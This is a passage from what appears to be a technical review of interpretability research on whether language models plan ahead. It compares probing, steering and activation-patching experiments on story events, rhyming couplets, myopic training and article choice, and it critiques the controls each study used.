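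They then replaced individual tokens with a paragraph break. A break placed five tokens early gave a similarity of 0.45 to the second paragraph, far above the usual level before the break. The model could evidently find the second topic before the first paragraph had ended, once a break made that topic relevant. It may have looked up the topic in its context when it had to start a new paragraph, or it may have made a plan at that moment. The timing alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

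### The animal-story dispute

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made the broadest claim from decoding in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to predict six properties of a model's whole response from its activations at the end of the prompt. These included the response's length, the number of reasoning steps, the multiple-choice answer given after an explanation, and the animal that would appear in a story. If a probe succeeds beyond a trivial level, they conclude that the model plans its response.

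The study's design partly accounts for next-token leakage, because it uses properties that the first token of the response doesn't determine. It accounts less for information in the prompt. For the animal task, the study compared a four-way classifier with random guessing, which is right a quarter of the time. But a story that opens beside a pond is more likely to feature a frog than one that opens in a kitchen, so a classifier that saw only the opening sentence could also beat random guessing. In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the rank correlation between predicted and actual response length was 0.85, but length can also be predicted from some prompts, such as a request for a haiku.

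Dong and colleagues tested whether their probes work on a second dataset for the same task. The animal probes still beat random guessing when trained on one collection of short stories and tested on another, so they hadn't simply memorized quirks of one collection. But a pond makes a frog more likely in both collections, so this test can't distinguish an animal the model has planned from one that the opening sentence makes likely.

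Hanna and Ameisen reproduced the decoding and then tested whether the activations caused the animal to appear. They started from 1,000 opening sentences and kept the stories in which the model introduced one of its four most common animals. For Llama-3-8B, the only model both papers tested, the probes worked about as well as in the original study. Probes on the Qwen-3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters had F1 scores near 0.6, and those on the other Qwen-3 models scored below 0.5.

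Yet when they patched the last prompt token at all layers, the donor's animal appeared in fewer than 10 percent of cases.

Next-token leakage can't easily explain this result, because starting with the donor's next token should, if anything, have made the donor's animal more likely. Under those conditions, a low success rate is stronger evidence than a high one would have been.

Even the rate of up to 10 percent may overstate how much the patch transferred. Hanna and Ameisen report that the animal changed in some way in fewer than 30 percent of cases. Suppose a patch carried no information about the donor's animal but disrupted the recipient in 30 percent of runs, and each time the model switched at random to one of the other three common animals. The donor's animal would then appear in

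$$0.30\times\tfrac{1}{3}=0.10$$

or 10 percent of runs. Shuffling the donors' labels would show how much of the measured rate is accidental.

Hanna and Ameisen doubt that the models planned the animal, because the patch failed and the words before the animal were generic. The failed patch is evidence against forward planning. The generic words are evidence only against backward planning, since a model could select "fox" early and still precede it with words that would suit any other animal.

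They also note that Llama-3-8B responded to the patch more than the other models did, and that of the four model families in the original study, Llama was the only one they retested on the same model. They add that if several features together determine the animal, an intervention would have to reach all of them to have a strong effect. Patching all layers at the last token covers any feature stored there, but the model can still attend to the recipient's opening sentence, which remains in its context. The result is therefore good evidence only that the last token's activations don't control the animal by themselves, and it doesn't address the other five properties that Dong and colleagues decoded.

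Transplanting the same activations into an empty context might well produce the donor's animal more often, because no surrounding text would compete with them. That result would show that the activations contain enough information to suggest an animal. It wouldn't contradict the failed patch, because Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the model relies on that information when the rest of the prompt is available.

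### Text-only predictors of story events

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the text itself as a baseline in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*. They had four models write 500 stories each from the same prompt, "Write a long story", so differences between prompts couldn't help a probe. Any cue had to come from what the model had written so far.

An LLM annotator divided the stories into 23,355 events and labelled each as a change in a character's mind, the relations between characters, or the outside world. An event could have more than one label. For a sample of stories, a majority of three human judges accepted 92 percent of the events. At the end of each event, linear probes predicted the labels of the next event and later ones.

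The simplest baseline predicts every label at its usual frequency. Another uses only the number of sentences and tokens so far. For the main comparison, Jung and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on embeddings of the text up to that point, either as a whole or averaged over sections. The table gives the average precision for the next event, which is 1 when a probe ranks all the true cases first. The text column shows the better of the two main embeddings.

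| Model | Label frequency | Length so far | Text embedding | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.472 | 0.541 | 0.611 | 0.701 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.430 | 0.520 | 0.602 | 0.643 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.473 | 0.590 | 0.673 | 0.754 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.466 | 0.513 | 0.575 | 0.656 |

Length alone predicts better than label frequency in every model, presumably because some kinds of event are more common near the start or end of a story, so beating label frequency is weak evidence of lookahead. Text embeddings are a considerably stronger baseline, but the activations still predict the next event better in all four models.

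From the second event on, the probes never significantly outperformed both text embeddings, although they beat label frequency for at least the next four events in every model. Four events ahead in Gemma, for instance, the activation probe scored 0.160 above label frequency but 0.022 below the better text embedding. A comparison with label frequency alone might therefore suggest that the models represented several future events, when the probes may have decoded only what a reader could infer from the story so far.

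This comparison can't prove that the activations lack a longer plan, or that their advantage in predicting the next event reflects a plan. An activation is a function of the preceding text and the model's weights, so it can't contain facts about the story that the text lacks. But it can make information easier for a linear probe to find, and it can reflect the particular model's tendencies, which another company's embedding model has no information about. Jung and colleagues therefore claim only an advantage over the embeddings and probes they tested. For three of the four models, an embedding of just the last three sentences did better than either main embedding, though still worse than the activation.

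Next-token leakage could also contribute to the advantage for the next event. Events were 344 characters apart on average, about the length of a short paragraph. An activation that favours "But" or a second character's name as the next word may help predict a quarrel without representing the quarrel itself. A text predictor that also received the next few tokens would test this, combining the text baseline with the revealed-token baseline of *ParaScopes*. Any remaining advantage of the activation would be harder to attribute to those tokens.

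Jung and colleagues then tried to change the events. They added the direction their probe used to predict a social event, meaning a change in relations between characters, to OLMo's activations at the last prompt token and every later step. They tested several strengths on 100 stories per condition. At the second-highest strength, adding the direction raised the share of social events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24 points. A random direction of the same size lowered the share by 7 points, so disturbing the activations does not by itself explain either change.

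At the highest strength, the changes grew to 26 and 33 points, but the stories got worse. Among the 100 stories that the direction pushed towards social events, the annotator found disruptive repetition in 8 and no events at all in 7. The intervention also changed the share of other kinds of event.

The same method failed in Gemma, even though the probes had predicted the next event better there than in any other model. In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, no steering strength made social events more common in one direction and less common in the other, as intended. At higher strengths, both directions made them less common, and at the two highest, every steered story broke down. So a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to whether steering along its direction would control the text.

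The success in OLMo is evidence that the direction affects what the model writes, but not that the model had planned the next event. Jung and colleagues changed the activations at every token, so the direction could have worked by making words about conversation and relationships slightly more likely each time. This would produce more social events even if no activation represented an event in advance. Patching once, at the end of an event, and forcing the same next few words in every condition would test more directly whether the information the probe found there affects the next event.

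## Rhyming couplets: one question under different controls

Rhyming couplets are easier to use in a planning experiment than story events, which can come anywhere in the text and need an annotator to recognize them. The second line of a couplet has to end on a word that rhymes with the end of the first, so a researcher knows in advance where the target will be and can score it with a pronouncing dictionary. In the couplets that Ma and Rui used, the rhyme came eight tokens after the line break on average, which leaves room for a plan to shape the words in between.

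Couplets also have a weakness as a test of planning, because the word that sets the rhyme stays in the context. A model can write most of the second line without representing its ending, then attend to the rhyme word when it needs one. Whether an experiment can tell this apart from planning depends largely on where it intervenes. The last word of the first line is the rhyme cue, while the line break after it is the same token whatever the rhyme. Several research teams have intervened on models writing couplets, and their conclusions range from planning in every model tested to planning in none.

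### Planned words in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers at Anthropic started this line of work in 2025 with the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To see how it chose the ending, they used a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a model's activity into features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), a later attempt to repeat the experiment on open models, reports that Anthropic's transcoder had 30 million features. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

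The Anthropic team then intervened in three ways:

- **Suppression.** With the "rabbit" features suppressed, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".
- **Injection.** The team injected a feature for a chosen word, such as "green", at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended with the injected word in 70 percent of cases.
- **Position sweep.** The team suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at one token of the prompt at a time. Only the line break had any effect.

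The switch from "rabbit" to "habit" is the most informative of these results. Both words rhyme with "grab it", so the intervention changed the target word without changing the rhyme, and a stored rhyme sound can't explain the switch. The words before the ending also changed, from a comparison that suits a rabbit to a description that suits a habit, as we would expect if the model planned backward from the final word.

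Injecting "green" is weaker evidence, because the feature might make the word more likely throughout the line, so that some lines end with it by accident. To check for this, a researcher would need to know how often the word also appeared elsewhere in the line. The sweep moved features for particular words, so it can't show that the last word of the first line is unimportant. Maar and colleagues point out that the Anthropic team did not analyse the activations there.

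The results are also hard to check because the model and the transcoder are proprietary, and Jacopin found no record of how strongly the team steered. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. It suggested that the transcoder might have missed some, or that the model might not always plan.

### The same couplet in small models

Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They ran their two-part test on every token before the rhyme in that line and found no latent that passed both checks. They also inspected the latents behind "habit" by hand and found that one group responded to sounds such as "et" and another to compulsion, as in "had to grab" or "must". Latents that promote "habit" itself had a causal effect only at the final step. Nainani and colleagues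 conclude that the model improvised, combining the sound and the theme when it needed a word.

The test would miss a plan that the model stores early and uses only at the end. It could also miss a latent for the rhyme sound, even if that latent determined the ending, because the test looks for the later word itself. The result also comes from only one prompt. It is still a useful contrast with Claude, because the two models produced equally good rhymes and a reader could not have told from the text which one had planned.

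Jacopin tried to repeat the position sweep on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The main prompts were four-line poems that stopped just before the final rhyme word. The intervention raised the injected word's probability from about 0.00000005 to 0.48 in Gemma 2 2B, and it raised it to 0.85 in Llama 3.2 1B. As in Claude, the intervention worked at only one position, but in these two models that position was the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to write the rhyme word anyway. Intervening at the line breaks had no effect in any of the four models.

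Jacopin had earlier read this pattern as a replication. The first version of *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) called the last prompt token "the planning site". A correction in July 2026 withdrew that label because Anthropic's planning site was the line break, which had no effect in these models. Only the shape of the graph, a flat line with a single spike, had replicated.

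A control with random features shows that a peak at the last token means little by itself. When Jacopin injected ten random features one at a time, the word each feature promotes most also gained most at the last token, in all ten cases in Gemma and nine of ten in Llama. The gains were tiny, at most 0.003 in probability, so the choice of feature affected the size of the real effect but not its location. An intervention just before the output has the most direct path to it, whatever the intervention contains. This doesn't explain the result in Claude, where the spike was at the line break and not at the end of the line.

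Jacopin then matched the Anthropic setup more closely by ending the prompt at the line break and letting the models write the whole line. Steering at the line break made the injected word the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme, six words later, did not change. This is an unusually clear case of next-token leakage. If Jacopin had counted the injected word anywhere in the line as a success, the success rate would have been about 98 percent.

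Jacopin's choice of features probably contributed to this. The Anthropic team traced features back from a particular rhyme, whereas Jacopin searched for features whose output points directly at a rhyme word. Such features are likely to make the model write the word immediately. Jacopin acknowledges that a plan could exist in features the search didn't find.

The last experiment avoids this problem by not using features. Jacopin took pairs of poems that differed in the rhyme at the end of the third line, and copied the whole residual stream at the line break, at every layer, from one poem (the donor) to the other. The donor's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. The experiment was large enough to detect an effect of 1.4 percent. Whatever these models store at the line break has almost no influence on the rhyme while the original rhyme word is still in the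 context. Jacopin treats this as a limit on the Claude result, not a refutation, which seems right given the difference in size between the models.

### Steering the cue

Maar and colleagues draw the broadest conclusion, that implicit planning is "a universal mechanism" present in models from 1 billion parameters upwards. They tested 23 models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families on 20 pairs of rhyme families, drawn from a set of ten. For each pair they sampled 1,000 steered couplets, 50 for each of 20 first lines not used to compute the steering vector.

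Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all the models. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. Only the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B fell well short of that rate.

Last-word steering shows that the last word controls the rhyme, which there was already little doubt about. Steering from "brick" towards "rain" mostly changes the cue, and cue leakage predicts the same success rate as planning does. Last-word steering therefore can't support the claim of universality.

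Ma and Rui's controls at the same position don't help to tell planning from a swapped rhyme cue. They replaced the activation at the last word with a zero vector or with one from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Both controls almost never produced the donor's rhyme, and the upper end of the 95 percent interval was at most 17 percent at any layer. The real patch from "fear" onto "fright" produced the donor's rhyme at a peak rate of 96 percent in Gemma-3-27B and 90 percent in Qwen3-32B. Ma and Rui conclude that the effect depends on the identity of the donor's rhyme word and not on general disruption. That is correct, but we would expect the same results if the patch swaps the cue.

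Other work shows how a model can find a rhyme at the last moment. In Llama 3.2, *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025) identifies an attention head that attends from the final token back to the word to rhyme with and moves information about its sound. Two other heads behave almost identically. With all three disabled, the model produced no correct rhyming tokens, but leaving any one of them intact restored its original ability. These heads need only the word to rhyme with, so a model that has them can rhyme well without choosing its own rhyming word in advance.

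Hanna and Ameisen found a similar mechanism in Qwen-3. When they strengthened the features that mark an approaching line ending, the models above 0.6 billion parameters rhymed more than two words too early, sometimes several times in one line, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they suppressed those features throughout the second line of couplets that the models had originally rhymed, the text remained fluent, but the share of correct rhymes fell below 20 percent. The models therefore seem able to produce the rhyme at any point in the line, with a separate signal determining when they do.

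These results also affect Hanna and Ameisen's claim of forward planning. When they steered the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, up to about 40 percent of the lines from the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models had the new rhyme. The 14-billion-parameter model normally rhymes about 60 percent of the time. The steering result meets their definition of planning, but the steered features represent a sound the first line has already supplied, and they need not specify any word planned for the second line.

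### The line break

Two teams also found an effect at the line break, in different ways and partly in different models.

Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme strongly from the line break only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3-27B, in both the base and the instruction-tuned versions. Steering there worked slightly less well than steering at the last word. They attribute the difference to some information bypassing the line break, because later tokens can still attend to the unsteered rhyme word.

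Ma and Rui first trained linear probes to predict the second line's rhyme word from activations at the line break and at later tokens. As a negative control, they trained similar probes on 1,200 passages of general text. The control probes did no better at predicting eight tokens ahead than a baseline that uses only word frequency. The couplet probes did far better at about the same distance. So activations at the line break contain information about the rhyme word that activations don't generally contain about text eight tokens ahead.

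The control doesn't show that this information is a plan, because general text lacks both a rhyme word and a rhyme to plan for. The activation at the line break may only contain the sound of the rhyme word, copied there by attention, and the patching results suggest this happens in most models. In Gemma-3-12B, for example, the probe did better at the line break than at the first token of the second line, yet patching the line break at all layers produced the donor's rhyme in none of 100 completions.

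The table brings together the line-break results for models of different sizes.

| Model | Intervention at the line break | Effect on the rhyme | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models up to 2.6B | Whole residual stream, all layers | 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without the patch | Jacopin |
| Gemma 2 9B | Steering vector, one layer | Nearly as strong as at the last word | Maar and colleagues |
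| Gemma-3-12B | Patch, all layers | 0 percent | Ma and Rui |
| Gemma-3-27B | Patch, all layers | 67 percent | Ma and Rui |
| Gemma-3-27B | Steering vector, one layer | 85 to 95 percent at layers 30 to 40 | Ma and Rui |
| Qwen3-32B | Patch, all layers | 1 percent | Ma and Rui |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Patch, all layers | 2 percent | Ma and Rui |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Injected word features | 70 percent of lines end in the injected word | Anthropic's researchers |

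Ma and Rui report a causally active planning site at the line break in only one of the 14 models they tested, Gemma-3-27B. They did not test Gemma 2, so this doesn't conflict with the result for Gemma 2 9B. The table shows that size alone can't explain the effect, since a model with 9 billion parameters has it but one with 12 billion and one with 70 billion don't.

For Gemma-3-27B, the rate at the best single layer was 63 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 48 to 78 percent. The interval is wide because the 100 completions came from only five pairs of prompts, and the rate ranged from 40 to 90 percent across pairs. But even the lower end of the interval is far above the rates in the other models.

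Ma and Rui used the zero vector and the unrelated sentence only in their experiments at the last word, so the paper's one positive result at the line break lacks these controls. The gap is probably not serious, because disruption might stop a model from rhyming with "fright", but there is no reason it would make the model rhyme with "fear". The 13 other models also give a rough idea of how often the donor's rhyme appears by accident after a line-break patch. With all layers patched, that rate was never above 7 percent.

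The forced prefix is a stronger safeguard. All five prompt pairs included a three-word prefix, which rules out the failure Jacopin observed, where the injected word opens the line and has no further effect. The Anthropic team, Maar and colleagues, and Hanna and Ameisen let their models write the second line freely, so their results include any effect that passes through the line's first words.

Ma and Rui also ran controls on the five attention heads that carry the effect. Patching only the one, two or three heads that attend most strongly from the line break to the rhyme word had almost no effect. Adding heads to the five did not help, and with 15 heads the rate fell from 57 to 32 percent. The rate stayed at zero for randomly chosen heads and for a control set based on the comma before the line break.

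These controls make it very unlikely that patching an arbitrary handful of heads would redirect the rhyme. They do not show whether the activations at the line break encode a chosen word or only the sound copied from the cue.

Ma and Rui describe a "handoff" in Gemma-3-27B at around layer 30, where patching the last word stops working and patching the line break starts to work. Maar and colleagues tested the same model by blocking later tokens from attending to one or both positions. The model rhymed poorly with both blocked but still rhymed well with either one available, so the information had not simply moved from the last word to the line break. The two findings are consistent if the model normally relies mostly on the line break but can fall back on the last word. Single-layer patches would show a handoff whether or not the model has this fallback, because a patch to the last word above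 layer 30 comes too late to change what the five heads, in layers 28 and 30, have already copied.

### A sound or a word

An observation about Gemma 2 9B helps rule out the explanation that the line-break effect only reflects the sound of the preceding word. Maar and colleagues found a sparse-autoencoder latent that fires on words rhyming with "night". In a sample of 100 couplets with that rhyme, it also fired on the line break after the first line, when the model still had a rhyme to find, but not on the one after the second. Both line breaks follow a word that rhymes with "night", so the latent should have fired on both if it were only responding to that sound.

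The second line break thus serves as a negative control. In Llama 3.1 8B, where steering at the line break fails, a similar latent fired on the rhyming words, but it fired no more on the following line break than on words from another rhyme family. The latent in Gemma also affects the output. Maar and colleagues used the difference between two such latents to steer from an "-eep" rhyme towards "-ight" at the line break, and got the new rhyme in 832 of 1,000 lines.

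So Gemma 2 9B prepares something specific at the right moment, but it may be only the rhyme sound, since the latent responds to "night", "light" and "bright" alike. To test whether a model has selected a particular word, a researcher has to keep the rhyme fixed and change the target word, as the Anthropic team did with "rabbit" and "habit".

Maar and colleagues tried this in an appendix. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write first lines that strongly suggested either "night" or "light" as the couplet's final word, and kept the few for which the model chose the suggested word at least 80 percent of the time. From these they computed a steering vector between the two words and applied it at the line break after "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight". The two words rhyme, so a vector that encoded only their shared sound could not favour one over the other. The probability of the chosen word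 changed by at most 20 percent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 percent in Gemma-3-27B.

Of the open-model experiments, this one comes closest to using a donor with the same cue and a different target. It suggests that Gemma-3-27B's activations at the line break encode more than the rhyme sound. But a first line that strongly suggests "night" probably mentions darkness or stars, so the vector may encode that topic as well as, or instead of, the word. A model steered towards darkness would end more lines in "night" without having chosen the word in advance. The test also used only one first line, so it's unclear how far the result generalizes. Better donors would share a topic and a rhyme and differ only in the ending, but they are hard to construct because which ending is likelier usually depends on the topic.

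Maar and colleagues say that steering towards single words works "very little" in the models they analysed, and suggest that larger models may plan for specific words. On this reading, Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses words in advance, while smaller models store at most a rhyme family.

### Whether the second line prepares for its rhyme

If a model uses a plan to write towards its ending, the words before the ending should make the ending easier to guess. Two teams tested this and reached opposite conclusions, but they asked different questions.

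In Maar and colleagues' fill-in test, which they call regeneration, the model supplies a new last word for the second line without seeing the first. Some rhyme families are common in ordinary text, so they estimated a chance level from how often the new words belonged to families other than the intended one. All 23 models scored above that level. When a line had been written under steering, the new last word belonged to the rhyme family steered toward about as often as it belonged to the original family for ordinary lines.

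This evidence for planning is better than the steering result, because the cue is no longer in the context when the model supplies the word. But beating chance doesn't require a plan that spans the line, for two reasons:

- **The topic may favour the rhyme.** First lines that end in "night" or "light" are probably about evenings and lamps more often than lines that end in "brick". A second line on the same subject would then make "light" a likely ending whether or not the model had prepared for it. Steering reduces this problem, because the first line then comes from a different rhyme family, but an average over 85 lines that end in "-ight" words may carry some of their usual subject matter too.
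- **The preparation may be very late.** The test removes only one word. A model that improvises until it has written "bathed in a" and then chooses "golden light" as a phrase would pass. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B that carry the rhyme to later tokens. In four examples, patching them alone recovered 59 to 93 percent of the steering effect on the choice between the original and the steered wording. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually affect the predicted word only towards its end.

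Both possibilities are testable. A researcher could regenerate the endings of second lines that cover the same subjects but were not written to rhyme, which would show how much the topic contributes. Removing the last two, three or four words instead of just one would show how early the preparation begins.

Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in place and found that the steered wording made the new rhyme no more likely than the original wording did. So they see no strong evidence of backward planning in Qwen-3's couplets.

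They first checked whether steering affects the wording at all by counting how many tokens a steered line shares with the original before the two diverge. They compared this with lines the model wrote without steering but with random sampling. Steered lines diverged earlier than sampled ones in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, but not in the two smallest. The larger models therefore changed their wording in response to the new rhyme, but not in a way that made the rhyme easier to reach. Part of the change may be disruption caused by steering, which random sampling doesn't reproduce. Steering equally hard with features unrelated to rhyme would give a better baseline.

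Another of their comparisons suggests the opposite. Without steering, the models produced the original rhyme almost every time after the original wording, but only about 60 percent of the time after the steered wording. This could mean that the original words had prepared for the original rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen are cautious because they had selected couplets that the models rhymed successfully, which guarantees a score near 100 percent for the original wording.

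The results of the two tests can both hold for the same model, because regeneration can detect weak preparation that has little practical effect when the model can attend to the first line.

Hanna and Ameisen also found signs of planning over a few words. In a minority of Qwen-3's couplets, a feature for a specific word was active before the model wrote the phrase leading up to it, as with "night" before "in the night". To test such features outside poetry, they strengthened them in fragments of children's stories. In one story, a girl who "saw a cat and started to follow it" instead "saw a cat in the night". Larger models adapted their wording like this more often, but even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10 percent of outputs contained the feature's word, made sense and had wording that fitted the word. These results are better evidence for planning short phrases than for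 planning whole lines, and planning a short phrase is enough to pass the regeneration test.

### What is still in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about whether a stored rhyme sound counts as planning, which further experiments won't settle. The teams' measurements agree at the last word, where intervening changes the rhyme in nearly every model that can rhyme.

Jacopin's measurements still conflict with those of Maar and colleagues. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin reports that six methods based on the residual stream, including steering vectors and activation patching, all failed to redirect rhymes in Gemma 2 2B. With steering vectors, the success rate was below 0.5 percent for each of 20 rhyme groups. Jacopin concluded that only sparse features reveal the rhyme plan. That is unlikely to hold in general, because Maar and colleagues succeeded with the same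 kind of vector. The July correction limits the claim to the six methods as tested. Jacopin used four-line poems and Maar and colleagues used couplets, but neither paper establishes whether this difference explains the failure.

The larger open questions are why Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3-27B use the line break when Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-70B don't, and whether using it gives them better rhymes. It is also unclear whether the models that use the line break store a word there or just a sound. The "night" and "light" experiment gives some evidence that Gemma-3-27B stores a word, but it needs many more first lines and donors matched for topic. The evidence for a planned word is more direct in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it comes from a few examples that outside researchers can't rerun.

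## Positive controls: tasks that require looking ahead

Most experiments that patched the line break of a couplet found almost no effect on the rhyme. Jacopin's sample was large enough to detect even a small rise in the donor's rhyme, but that doesn't show that copying one position would redirect a plan if the model had one. The plan might be spread over several positions, or the recipient's own first line might override it. To find out, researchers need a positive control, a case where the model is known to look ahead and the same intervention should work.

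As with placebo tests, a null result means little unless the test would probably have found an effect if there were one. Positive controls show how often a test detects planning when it is present. Models trained without any incentive to prepare for later tokens help show how often the test gives a false positive.

### A task that only preparation can solve

Wu and colleagues built both reference points in 2024. At each position $n$, their model received a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which was 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It had to output

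$$y_n=(1-z_n)\,x_n+z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10\,x_{n-i})$$

The model only has to repeat its input when the switch is off, but it needs the sines of the ten previous inputs when the switch is on. The sine of $10x_n$ is therefore useless at position $n$ but may be needed at any of the next ten positions. A two-layer transformer can solve the task by computing one sine per position in its first layer and adding up the stored values in its second. If it computes no sines until the switch is on, the second layer has to compute all ten at once, which is much harder with the same number of parameters.

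Wu and colleagues trained the comparison models myopically, so training didn't push them to store the sines. In myopic training, each position computes the keys and values of earlier positions from a detached copy of their activations. The copy contains the same numbers, but training treats them as constants. An error at position $n$ can therefore change how the model reads an earlier position, but it can't push the model to compute something more useful there.

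The table gives the resulting losses, divided by $p$. A model that always outputs zero would score 1.26.

| Training | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.3$ | $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

When $p$ is 0.01, the probability that a given sine is not needed at any of the next ten positions is $0.99^{10}$, or about 90 percent. The normally trained model still learned to compute the sines.

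The task is a good positive control for probes. Linear probes recovered $\sin(10x_n)$ after the first layer, and they could not have computed it from $x_n$, because the two are almost uncorrelated. The task would also suit activation patching. The model's outputs never become its inputs, so a patch can affect later positions only through attention. A copied activation would carry $x_n$ as well as $\sin(10x_n)$, which would normally allow cue leakage, but the myopic models' losses suggest that a network of this size can't recompute the sines when it needs them.

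### How much language models prepare

Natural text has no such guarantee. When Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on passages of 64 tokens, the loss was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not attend to earlier tokens at all scored 5.33. Myopic training therefore kept about 94 percent of the benefit of context:

$$\frac{5.33-3.40}{5.33-3.28}\approx 0.94$$

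With a gap of 0.12, the normal model could still be predicting the next token much less well at each position in return for a large gain at later ones. To check, Wu and colleagues trained another model only to predict the next token, using the normal model's frozen activations as context. It scored 3.26, so helping later positions seems to worsen the normal model's score at each position by only about 0.02.

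The gap grew with model size across the Pythia models, from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues started both kinds of training from Pythia's published weights, which came from normal training. The myopic versions may therefore have kept some of the preparation they had already learned, which would make the measured gaps too small.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (March 2026) reports a much larger gap in very small models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 2.53 under normal training and 3.29 under myopic training. The models and texts differ from those in the GPT-2 experiment, so neither gap is a general estimate of how much language models prepare for later tokens. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well in both kinds of model, so the myopic models had not simply failed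 to learn the language.

The same study shows why a myopic model is an imperfect negative reference. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature learned because it helps at one position can also appear at others, where it has no immediate use. In one toy task, the first half of each sequence was random, and the second half repeated the token that had been most frequent in the first. Tracking the most frequent token so far does not help a model predict the random half. Within that half, probes recovered this token least well from models that were myopic and also used separate weights for the two halves. With shared weights, a test can find information about later tokens even though training never rewarded the model for preparing it.

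Gemma 2 2B is too large to retrain in this way, so the researchers removed one feature at a time at a position $i$ and measured how far the model's predictions moved. With $d_j$ for the change in the prediction of token $j$, they computed

$$Q=\frac{\sum_{j>i+1}d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

A high $Q$ means the feature matters mostly for later tokens, which suggests pre-caching. The text stayed the same, so the later changes came entirely through attention. Using this measure, the study found that pre-cached features are less informative about future tokens than directly useful ones.

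If the features that best reveal later tokens are mostly those that drive the next one, a transplant is especially likely to leak the next token when its activation was chosen because later tokens can be decoded from it. A researcher could instead transplant only high-$Q$ features, which would weaken the leak while keeping the part of the activation most likely to hold preparation for later tokens.

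Running one measure on two contrasting tasks gives both reference points. *Internal Planning in Language Models* compressed activations into a small set of codes and estimated how much information the prompt's codes contained about those for later tokens. In an artificial grammar with mostly local rules, this information fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth generated token. In path-finding, where the model has to connect two points in a graph, it stayed high, and on short paths the prompt's codes contained more information about the second intermediate point than the first. The measure therefore detects a difference between the tasks. But the path-finding prompt allows only a few paths, whereas the grammar allows many continuations. Later tokens would therefore depend more on the prompt in path-finding even if the model worked out each step only when it reached it.

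### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Choosing between "a" and "an" in sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant" is the closest that ordinary language comes to a task that requires preparation. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models on 458 descriptions of this kind, 105 of which called for "an". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that needed it.

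Another test used 360 sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the choice between "is" and "are" depends on the number that follows. Models with at least 8 billion parameters always wrote "is" when it was correct, while smaller ones mostly wrote "are". The smaller models could do the subtraction, because they still answered "1" after the wrong verb. They failed to use the answer early enough to choose the right verb, which is the kind of failure a test of planning should detect.

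A model could choose the right article without planning if a phrase like "financial records" favours "an" by association. Hanna and Ameisen therefore looked for features at the last prompt token that represented the upcoming noun. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely in cases the model had got right, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely in cases the model had got wrong. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", which the models write by default.

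They used two controls:

- **Random features.** They changed an equal number of other features active at the same token. Setting these to zero occasionally did harm, but multiplying them did not help. This rules out a general disturbance, though a random feature seldom has anything to do with articles, so it is an easy control to beat.
- **Frozen features.** To test whether the representation of "accountant" simply raises the score of "an" directly, they changed the noun's features and held all other features at their original values, which left only the direct path. The effects became much weaker, and multiplying the noun's features now did harm as often as good. Most of the effect must therefore pass through other features, such as those that promote "an".

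A test in Chinese comes closer to a transplant. Chinese nouns take a measure word, rather like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread", and the right one depends on the noun. Using ten sentences, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for one sentence's noun and added those for another's. In up to 52 percent of cases, the model switched to the measure word it had used with the other noun. It did so about half as often with the other features frozen. This result is more specific than an improvement in accuracy, because each swap should produce a particular word.

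The Spanish version, with "el" and "la", failed. No model chose "la" correctly much more than 60 percent of the time, and changing the noun features had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen found few of these features. The models may not have planned, or the auxiliary network that extracts the features may have missed the noun features.

Hanna and Ameisen used the same models and the same kind of features for the English article task and the couplets. Their method detected backward planning in the article task, so their failure to find strong backward planning in couplets doesn't mean the method can never detect it. But the article task shows only that the method works when the noun comes right after the article. A plan for a rhyme eight tokens away could be stored differently.

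### A forecast of the next word

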